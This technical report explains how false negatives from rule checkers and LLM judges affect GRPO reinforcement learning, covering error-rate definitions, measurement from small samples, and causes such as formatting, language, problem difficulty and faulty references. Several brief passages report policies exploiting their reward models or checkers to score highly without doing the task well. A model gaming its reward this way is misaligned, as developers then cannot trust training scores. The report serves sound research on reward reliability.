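# False negatives in LLM-judge rewards: how they affect reinforcement learning, and how to choose a filter threshold

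## Background: how a judge's score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, an automatic procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write an ideal answer for the model to copy, but the training depends on the scores being accurate. If the procedure gives a good answer a low score, an error known as a false negative, training makes similar good answers less likely.

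The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever scores its outputs is the *checker*. The checker can be a program that compares answers with a key, a suite of software tests, or a second language model, called an *LLM judge*.

### The training loop

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of training into four steps: sampling, scoring, normalization and update.

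In the sampling step, the policy answers the same prompt several times. It draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the answers differ. Each answer is called a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on DeepSeek's mathematics model, used groups of 64, while more recent work often uses 16 or 8. The checker then gives each rollout a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.

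A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other rollouts did. Normalization therefore turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the rollout lies above or below its group's average. The usual formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average as the expectation:

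A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

If a checker makes no mistakes on a group of eight rollouts, four good and four bad, it gives each good rollout a reward of 1 and each bad one a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Each good rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each bad one gets −1.

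When successes are rare, each success gets a large positive advantage and each failure a small negative one. With one good rollout in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the good rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each bad one gets −0.38. If all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. A group in which every reward is 0 is an *all-fail group*. Groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker is correct, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors.

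The update step changes each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, raising it for positive values and lowering it for negative ones. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage, so one verdict on the final answer applies to the whole response, including any correct steps. To limit abrupt changes to the policy, the algorithm clips updates that would change a token's probability too much at once and penalizes drift from a reference model. The loop then repeats with the updated policy, so the checker keeps receiving new kinds of output.

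*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or more than five million scored responses. Human graders could not keep up, so a program or a model has to do the scoring.

### Rules, reward models and judges

A program can check an answer when the correct answer has a definite form. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and compared it with the known result; for programming, it ran the code against test cases. The developers did not use trained scoring models for these tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, getting high scores without doing the task well. But rules can reject correct answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker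 that compares strings, which may reject 1/e² − 1/6 because the answer key has the equivalent expression (6 − e²)/(6e²).

A *reward model* is a model trained to output a numerical quality score. Helpfulness has no answer key to check responses against, so *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred.

An LLM judge needs no special training, though some developers fine-tune one. It receives the prompt, the rollout and grading instructions, sometimes with a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several scoring methods in medicine and science. In one, the judge rated a response from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. In another, the judge answered yes or no to each criterion in a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria written for that prompt.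 The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3. A response that meets the essential and optional criteria earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Rubrics seem to be worth the effort. In the best rubric-based variant, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating. This beat plain ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

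Developers use judges when no rule can determine whether an output is good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of a medical or scientific answer depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning, and comparison with an answer key captures at most the correctness. Creative writing has no answer key, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) treats it as a typical task without verifiable answers because its quality is subjective. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained on a judge's 0 or 1 scores and generally got better results than with a reward model's continuous scores. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) used a reward model that writes out its reasoning about a story, which makes it hard to distinguish from a judge.

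Translation falls somewhere in between. A sentence has many faithful translations, so a mismatch with a reference proves little, and automatic quality metrics can miss the one word that matters. *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a geometry problem in which "parallelogram" was translated as "quadrilateral", which changes the problem. COMET, a widely used translation metric, scored the faulty version higher (0.872) than the accurate one (0.831). Instead of grading the text, the researchers rewarded a translation if the policy could still solve the translated problem. Their checker is therefore an answer-matching rule that tests the translation only indirectly, and it makes the errors of such a rule.

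### Good and bad, accepted and rejected

With a yes-or-no checker, every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good** | True positive | False negative |
| **Output is bad** | False positive | True negative |

The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of good outputs that the judge rejects. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. For example, if a judge scores 60 good outputs and 40 bad ones, and it rejects 15 of the good ones and accepts 4 of the bad ones, its FNR is 15/60, or 25%, and its FPR is 4/40, or 10%.

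Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two rates as J = 1 − FNR − FPR. For the imaginary judge, J is 0.65, which is also the acceptance rate for good outputs (75%) minus the rate for bad ones (10%). With rewards of 0 and 1, J therefore equals the difference in average reward between good and bad outputs. Rad and colleagues interpret J = 1 as a perfect checker, J = 0 as one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often and so provides no information, and J below 0 as one that accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. Judges with different mixes of errors can have the same J. For example, a judge with an FNR of 35% and an FPR of zero also scores 0.65.

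Published error figures do not always use these denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues list agreement, false positives and false negatives for several judges. The three figures for each judge add up to 100%, so the false negative figure is a share of all verdicts. Calculated that way, the imaginary judge above would have a false negative figure of 15%, even though its FNR is 25%.

The table also depends on a standard of "good" that comes from outside the checker, and changing that standard can change which cell an output belongs in. Gupta and Joshi mention outputs that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Accepting such an output is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, but correct if the developer only wants right answers.

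### Low scores on a graded scale

Graded rewards have no single line between acceptance and rejection, so a false negative is harder to define. With a rubric, it can be defined for each criterion, because each still gets a yes or a no. Mahmoud and colleagues count errors at that level, comparing each verdict with those of a panel of stronger models. A wrong "no" then removes part of the reward. If a response meets all three criteria in the rubric above but the judge wrongly marks the one with weight 0.7 as unmet, the response earns 0.65 instead of 1.0. Some rubrics also list faults to avoid, and for those a wrong "yes" lowers the score of a good response.

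When a judge gives a single overall rating instead of scoring separate criteria, GRPO compares each rollout's rating with the rest of its group. A judge that marks every rollout two points too low also lowers the group's mean by two points, so the advantages don't change. Uneven marking does distort them, as when a good rollout gets 5 and others no better than it get 7. A harsh judge can therefore be harmless on a graded scale, provided it lowers every rating equally and no rating reaches the bottom of the scale. This no longer holds once someone converts the ratings into pass and fail.

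### The acceptance threshold and the filter threshold

Converting a judge's score into a pass/fail verdict requires an *acceptance threshold*, the score at which the verdict changes from reject to accept. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models every pass/fail verdict as an underlying score compared with one threshold, even if the judge doesn't report the score. With a prompted judge, the threshold may exist only in the wording of the prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges for verdicts on the same responses under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions, which in effect moves the threshold without specifying a number.

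Converting a graded score to pass/fail discards information. In Cole's example, a judge grades each criterion as fully met, partly met or not met, and a pass mark at "fully met" gives partly met and unmet criteria the same score of 0. In GRPO, this can leave rollouts with tied rewards and therefore identical advantages. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions, and the ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. The policies trained on ratings had a modest edge, scoring higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

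The *filter threshold*, unlike the acceptance threshold, determines whether to train on a prompt or rollout at all. It may apply to a judge's confidence, to the agreement between several judges, or to the share of a prompt's rollouts that succeed. *Coverage* is the share of the original prompts or rollouts left after filtering. People mix up the two thresholds because both can be cut-offs on the same score, but they affect a doubtful output differently. An output below the acceptance threshold gets a reward of 0, and if other rollouts in its group pass, training makes it less likely. An output that a filter removes gets no advantage, so training does not make it more or less likely.

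Liu and colleagues use both thresholds in one system. The policy translates an English mathematics problem and then tries several times to solve the translated version. Under the acceptance threshold, the translation gets a reward of 1 if it meets the language and format requirements and at least one attempt is correct. But when every attempt fails, the cause may be a bad translation or a problem too hard for the policy in any language. So the researchers first measure how often the policy solves the original English problem, and they use only problems at or above a chosen solve rate, the filter threshold, for translation training. With the filter, the FNR among the translations used for training fell from 31.3% to 5.2%, although the rule for accepting a translation stayed the same. The policy still trained on the discarded problems in English.

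### Random and systematic errors

Two checkers with the same FNR can make very different mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is good, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other feature of the prompt or output. A checker that flips a weighted coin to reject 20% of good outputs makes random errors. To study systematic errors, the researchers built faults into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. One version rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation, and another rejected correct answers written in English. Another produced false positives by accepting any output that contained a chosen keyword.

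The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. A coin-flipping checker has the same FNR throughout, because its verdicts don't depend on the policy's outputs. If a checker instead rejects every correct answer in one format and accepts all other correct answers, its FNR depends on how often the policy uses that format. If 30% of the policy's correct answers use it at first, the FNR starts at 30%, then falls to zero if the policy abandons the format or rises if the format spreads. An error rate measured before training therefore describes only the policy's outputs at that time.

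Errors that are random in this sense can still affect many rollouts at once. Plesner and colleagues study this in programming tasks, where the checker is a set of unit tests. They flip test results with a fixed probability in four ways: one result at a time, all results for one rollout, one test's result for the whole group, or every result for the whole group. The FNR and FPR for individual test results are the same in all four cases, but the fourth reverses a group's ranking, while the first spreads errors across the group. LLM judges are unlikely to fit any of these patterns exactly. Plesner and colleagues cite evidence that the position of an answer and the phrasing of the prompt affect judges' scores, so their errors are neither uniform nor independent.

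## How false negatives are measured

Researchers count false negatives by comparing a checker's verdicts with labels they trust more. To get a rate, they divide the number of wrongly rejected outputs by a total. Papers use different totals, and the choice can more than double the rate.

### One count, three rates

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, 700 good and 300 bad. The judge rejects 100 of the good ones and 280 of the bad ones. An author could report those 100 false negatives in three ways.

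| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | 100 of 700 good outputs | 14% |
| False omission rate | 100 of 380 rejected outputs | 26% |
| Share of all outputs | 100 of 1,000 outputs | 10% |

Only the FNR describes the judge alone. The other two figures also depend on how often the policy succeeds. If p is the share of outputs that are good, then:

false omission rate = FNR · p / (FNR · p + (1 − FPR)(1 − p))

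share of all outputs = FNR · p

If the judge's error rates stay at the values in the example (an FNR of 14.3% and an FPR of 6.7%) while p rises from 30% to 90%, as it might over a successful training run, the false omission rate climbs from 6% to 58%, and false negatives rise from 4% to 13% of all outputs. Anyone who mistook the false omission rate for the FNR would wrongly conclude that the judge had become far worse.

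The false omission rate is the share of rejected outputs that are good, so it helps a developer decide whether to recheck them. Calculating Youden's J, however, requires the FNR.

### The TinyV audit

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program that compares final answers with reference answers and allows for some differences in how people write the same expression. The problems came from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answered each problem four times. The researchers kept every answer that was in the required format but that Prime Verifier rejected, which left 226,000 answers to 95,000 problems.

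Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high, then graded these answers again. An answer counted as a false negative only if both models judged it correct, and 87,000 answers (38.5%) met this condition. Of the 95,000 problems, 40,000 (42.1%) had at least one false negative. Among problems from CN_K12, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the share of false negatives was above 50%.

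The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 answers themselves and agreed with the models on 199 (99.5%). The other answer lacked part of the solution. The answers the models called correct were therefore nearly always correct. Both models had accepted all 200, so the check doesn't measure how many correct answers they missed. Since an answer was excluded if either model rejected it, 38.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

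To find the causes, the researchers defined seven classes of mismatch with 31 subtypes and used Grok to assign the affected problems to them. The most common class was differences in language, as when the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". Formatting was second, for example missing spaces or different delimiters. Notation was third, where the reference might give the interval (−∞, −5) and the model writes k < −5. The other four classes cover equivalent expressions, different forms of the same number, the order and punctuation of lists, and the choice of symbols.

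The 38.5% is a false omission rate, because its denominator is the number of rejected answers. Xu and colleagues describe it that way in their introduction, but in the abstract they present it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, or over a million responses, so the 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of them. These counts are not enough to calculate the FNR, which also requires the number of correct answers that the program accepted. If the program had rightly accepted every answer outside the 226,000, the FNR would be about 10%. It would be higher if many of those other answers were wrong or in the wrong format.

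The same researchers later trained two models with this checker and measured false negatives against different totals, rollouts and prompts. False negatives made up about 20% of rollouts on average. By the end of training, 46.7% of prompts for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false negative. The prompt figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall during training.

### Where the trusted labels come from

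The most direct way to measure false negatives is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human labels as the truth and assume that annotators either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for short stories.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a stronger model label the answers and check a sample by hand. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had GPT-4o compare 8,000 mathematical answers with the reference answers. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some from general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, the rule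 checkers they studied had an average FNR of 14%. But GPT-4o could see the reference answers, which makes grading much easier, so its high agreement with people here is weak evidence of how well a model can label medical advice or fiction.

For software, a larger test suite can supply the trusted label, but tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programs that passed the original tests in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but failed an extended suite. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so relying on the extended suite would have mislabelled the other half.

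Mistakes in the trusted labels can raise or lower the measured FNR. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the bad outputs as good. That adds 15 outputs to the "good" group, and the judge has rejected about 14 of them, so the measured FNR rises from 14.3% to 114/715, or 15.9%. The same error rate has a much larger effect when good outputs are rare. With 100 good outputs and 900 bad ones, it would raise the measured FNR from 14% to 39%.

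Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 35 of the 700 good outputs (5%) as bad. If these 35 are a random selection, the measured FNR stays about the same, because the numerator and denominator shrink by about the same proportion. But the labeller may wrongly reject outputs for the same reason as the judge, such as an unusual format. If the judge also rejected all 35, the measured FNR falls from 100/700, or 14.3%, to 65/665, or 9.8%. A labeller that shares the judge's errors therefore makes the measured FNR too low.

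This is a good reason to take labels from a different model family and to have people check some of them. Adding more models helps less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement between models also doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong, because the checker and the labeller will then reject the same correct answers. The two models in the TinyV audit identified three questions with wrong reference answers.

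### Estimating the rate from a small sample

Labelling every rollout would defeat the purpose of an automatic judge, so developers estimate its error rates from a sample. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and it equals 1 − FNR. If the sample contains m₁ good outputs and the judge accepts a of them, the estimate is:

TPR = a / m₁

Suppose a developer labels 200 outputs and finds 140 good ones, of which the judge accepts 120. The estimated TPR is 120/140, or 85.7%, and the estimated FNR is 14.3%.

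An estimate from 140 outputs is imprecise, so it needs a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues build theirs with an adjusted version of the standard formula, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data to make the interval more reliable in small samples. For a single rate and a 95% interval, the usual adjustment is two of each:

adjusted FNR = (20 + 2) / (140 + 4) = 15.3%

margin = 1.96 × √(0.153 × 0.847 / 144) = 5.9 percentage points

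The interval runs from about 9% to 21%. With 1,000 labels and the same proportions, it narrows to between 12% and 17%.

The precision of the estimated false negative rate depends on the number of good outputs in the sample, not the total number of labels. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 200 labels yield about 20 good outputs. If the judge rejects three of those, the interval around the estimate runs from 5% to 37%, which is almost useless. Developers training on hard problems therefore need many more labels, or a way to find likely good outputs before labelling. Searching only the accepted outputs would miss every false negative. A developer can instead label random samples of accepted and rejected outputs separately, then weight the results by the number of outputs in each group.

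These intervals also assume that the outputs are independent. Rollouts for the same prompt often share a format or a difficulty, so a checker tends to get several of them wrong together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight rollouts for one prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight rollouts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Labeling one rollout from each of many prompts is therefore better. If the sample contains several per prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) did this in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* by repeatedly drawing random sets of problems and recalculating the error rates each time.

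Once the developer knows both error rates, the judge's acceptance rate can be converted into an estimate of the policy's true success rate. Lee and colleagues use a formula from medical screening:

true success rate = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J

In the original example, the judge accepts 620 of 1,000 outputs. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.067) / 0.79, which recovers the true 70%. The division by J means that a poor judge magnifies every error in the inputs. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

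[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − S)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + S² · FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ ] / J²

Here P is the acceptance rate, S is the estimated success rate, n is the number of judge verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the labelled sample. With 10,000 verdicts and the 200 labels above, uncertainty about the FNR contributes about 79% of the variance and the verdicts only 4%, so running the judge on more outputs would barely help. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a 95% interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels, even with unlimited verdicts. To use labels well, Lee and colleagues first label about ten good and ten bad outputs, then use the error rates in that batch to decide how many more of each to label.

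Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, found the same bottleneck when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. All the practical methods they tried did worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. In that paper, a "positive" is an incorrect response, so its false positive rate is what this report calls the FNR.

### Why the sample must come from the policy

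A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, provided the judge makes only random errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition and found a case where it fails badly. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Correcting one model's biology score with the judge's error rates on the other's answers made the better model appear worse, with statistical confidence. On mathematics, the gap in J was smaller and the interval included zero.

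Error rates also shift as training changes the policy, and the direction seems to depend on the checker. Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that as the model writing the answers got stronger, LLM judges without a reference answer accepted slightly more of its correct answers but far more of its wrong ones. A developer who tracked only the FNR would have thought the judge was improving. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

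These studies compare different models rather than stages of one training run, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for checkers that use a reference answer. Testing it requires measuring false negatives at the start and end of training. Huang and colleagues came close to doing this. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated answers, and compared the checker's average reward with GPT-4o's. This revealed a policy exploiting its checker after about 450 steps. But a difference in averages measures only net error, so 100 false negatives and 100 false positives would cancel out.

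The FNR also depends on problem difficulty. For the judges in *Variation in Verification*, Gupta and Joshi report an FNR of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A policy that learns to solve hard problems can therefore raise the overall FNR even if the judge's FNR at each level of difficulty stays the same. For example, if the share of good outputs that come from the hardest quarter grows from 10% to 30%, and the rest come from the easiest, the overall FNR rises from about 5% to about 15%. Some of the rejections counted as false negatives may be justified, because the researchers labelled responses by the final answer alone and some questions were multiple-choice.

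Language can have an equally large effect. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou gave three models the same 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, with eight answers per problem and language. An exact-match rule checked the answers, and a more flexible rule supplied the trusted labels. For Qwen3-8B, the FNR was 64.2% in Japanese (interval 55% to 73%), 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. Pooling the languages would give an FNR of about 26% and hide these differences. The cause was formatting, as the model had put the number in angle brackets in 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers.

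This gap between languages appeared only in the models' own outputs. On a fixed test set, where the researchers applied the same formatting variations to reference answers in all three languages, exact matching had an error rate of about 71% in each. The worst language differed between models, and was English for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a short GRPO run, accuracy on a test of 68 outputs rose from 65% to 74%, but the difference in error share between the best and worst languages went from 42 to 50 points. The sample is too small to show that the gap grew, but there is no sign that training closed it.

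### What to report

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol based on their survey. It covers the whole training experiment, because a checker's error rates are hard to interpret on their own.

| Area | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, settings for extracting answers and share of answers covered; whether it grades whole responses or parts; any limit on its output length; the grader used for final evaluation, listed separately |
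| Checker errors | Both error rates, or J and its confidence interval, measured on outputs from the policy itself when training begins and again when it finishes; whether errors are random or systematic; separate tests of false positives and false negatives; attempts to fool model-based checkers; share of invalid verdicts |
| Training | Trusted reward alongside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs; no use of entropy (the randomness of the policy's outputs) as evidence that training is healthy |
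| Evaluation | Several model families; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a check for leaked test questions; results by problem and category |
| Training without reference labels | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the labels the model generates |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; examples from other models filtered by true quality; published verdicts and code |

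The option to report J instead of the two error rates is too lenient for measuring false negatives, because J does not separate them from false positives. The most useful addition would be the number of good outputs accepted, good outputs rejected, bad outputs accepted and bad outputs rejected, for each language and difficulty level. Readers could then calculate both error rates and J, with an uncertainty interval for each.

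The share of invalid verdicts deserves more attention than it usually gets. A judge that runs out of space before reaching a verdict has neither accepted nor rejected the output. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues counted each such case as half an acceptance. If a training program instead gives these cases a reward of 0, every invalid verdict on a good output becomes a false negative, even if the judge's reasoning was correct up to that point.

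## Why judges reject good outputs

A more capable judge would prevent only some false negatives. A judge may misread a good answer, but it may also apply a faulty answer key or rubric exactly as written, in which case a more capable judge would also reject the good answer.

### Equivalent answers in another form

Most mathematical answers have several correct forms, and a simple rule may accept only one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3.

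*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures false negatives without human labels by rewriting a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, then running the checker on the result. The rewritten answer is still correct, so any rejection is a false negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers rejected between 4.8% and 46.2% of the same rewritten answers, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Some of these false negatives therefore come from settings that a developer could change in minutes. The percentages are not false negative rates for training, though, because a policy may rarely write answers in the tested forms.

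Rule checkers reject correct answers much more often outside mathematics. For the checkers that Huang and colleagues studied, Gupta and Joshi give average FNRs of 7% to 14% on mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Science answers probably contain more words and units, so there are more ways to write them.

An LLM judge can work out whether two expressions are equal. Huang and colleagues ran models of up to 7 billion parameters on answers that rule checkers had rejected. The models recognized complex equivalent forms by writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and larger models did better. Gupta and Joshi note that models trained specifically as checkers are more accurate than general ones but still miss valid variants.

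This flexibility doesn't guarantee a lower FNR. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. These figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which doesn't state the denominators. The false negative rates are probably shares of correct answers, and the false positive rates shares of wrong answers, because as shares of all verdicts they would mean that the judge was wrong about half the time.

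### Answers in another language

Gupta and Joshi note that when Xu and colleagues audited a rule checker, differences in language, formatting and notation were among the most common causes of false negatives. But a high FNR in one language can have little to do with the language itself. In the multilingual experiment by Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, which used an exact-match rule, one formatting pattern explained most of each model's errors. Qwen3-8B put angle brackets around its Japanese answers. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrapped English answers in text-formatting or mathematical markers, and the rule rejected about 34% of their correct English answers. Comparing numerical values instead of strings would have recovered 70% to 95% of the rejected correct answers in each model's worst language.

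The policy's true accuracy was a poor predictor of the rule's FNR. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 81% of the time in Chinese and 75% in Japanese, yet the rule's FNR was almost nine times as high in Japanese. The rule never accepted a wrong answer in any language, so all its errors were false negatives.

To separate formatting from ability, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a bare number on 20 other problems. The largest difference in FNR between languages was then 1.8 percentage points, compared with 57 in the main experiment, so the clearer answer format had removed nearly all the checker's bias. The policy itself was still 21 points less accurate in its worst language than in its best.

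An LLM judge probably wouldn't reject an answer over a pair of brackets, but it may handle some languages less well than others. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou cite earlier work in which the reliability of LLM judges varied by language. Their own error rates apply only to rule-based checks, so a developer who uses an LLM judge would have to measure its false negative rate in each language.

### Problems too hard for the judge

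A judge without a reference answer has to decide for itself whether a solution is right. *Variation in Verification* examined 15 models in this role. It measured a problem's difficulty by how often the same 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts each, and sorted the problems into four equal groups. The FNRs given earlier, 0.6% on the easiest problems and 49.0% on the hardest, come from these groups. The share of wrong answers that the judges caught did not change consistently with difficulty.

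Case studies suggest that judges reject some correct responses because of mistakes in their own solutions. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the result with the response, even when the instructions don't tell them to. If the judge's solution is wrong, a correct response looks wrong too. To see how common this was, the researchers took 5,000 correct responses at each level of difficulty, all graded by GPT-4o, and had a second model look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false negatives. They are therefore a major cause, but they don't explain most of the false negatives.

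On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a judge worse than a coin toss. Suppose the options are A, B and C, and the correct one is A, but the judge settles on B. It then accepts every response that chose B and rejects every response that chose A or C. If the wrong responses are split evenly between B and C, it misjudges all of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones. The researchers found below-chance accuracy on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

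A stronger model can be only slightly better as a judge. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both were around 70% accurate as judges (averaged over good and bad responses). Models that reason at length before answering also rejected more correct responses as problems got harder. Giving the judge a reliable reference answer probably helps more, because the judge then only has to compare two answers.

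A judge can be lenient even on hard problems. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested how well an LLM checks its own answers on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. A model that solves a problem a second time may well repeat its first answer, right or wrong, and so approve it. If so, a judge that compares responses with its own solution will be strict with another model's answers but lenient with its own.

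### Wrong and incomplete references

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but any fault in the reference can make it reject correct answers. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the reference lists only 23, a judge that follows the reference will reject 29. If the reference is wrong, that judge will reject every correct answer to the question.

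Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. On inspection, 16.4% of those answers (the false omission rate) were correct, either because the reference was incomplete or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. The survey also reports errors in the references themselves. In a sample of tasks that involve writing database queries, 62% had annotation errors, and 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong.

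A faulty reference can cause false negatives even when the judge compares answers perfectly. If 5% of prompts have a wrong reference answer and the policy solves those problems as often as the rest, the false negative rate is about 5%. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because the judge rejects every correct rollout for those prompts. Some faulty references cause no false negatives, since the policy may never produce an answer that conflicts with them.

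In programming, the tests serve as the reference, and models increasingly write them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote extra tests to stop wrong programs from passing (false positives). The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct solution, which is a false negative.

### Rubrics that leave out or confuse criteria

A rubric can exclude a good answer even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Suppose two drugs work equally well for a condition, but the rubric gives credit only for recommending the first. A response that recommends the second loses the points.

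Most published error rates for rubric judges don't include errors caused by rubrics that omit a valid approach. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models on answers to medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges they chose for training, wrongly marked a criterion as unmet in 6.8% of verdicts in medicine and 4.4% in science. These are shares of all verdicts, so the FNRs must be higher. If the panel considered half the criteria met, they would be 13.6% and 8.8%. But the panel used the same rubrics as the judge, so when a rubric omitted a valid approach, both would have withheld the points and the comparison would have counted the verdict as correct.

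A rubric judge can produce few false negatives and still be inaccurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest false negative figures of the five judges that Mahmoud and colleagues list, at 1.0% in medicine and 1.5% in science. It was also the least accurate, because it wrongly marked criteria as met in 37.1% of medicine verdicts and 31.0% of science verdicts.

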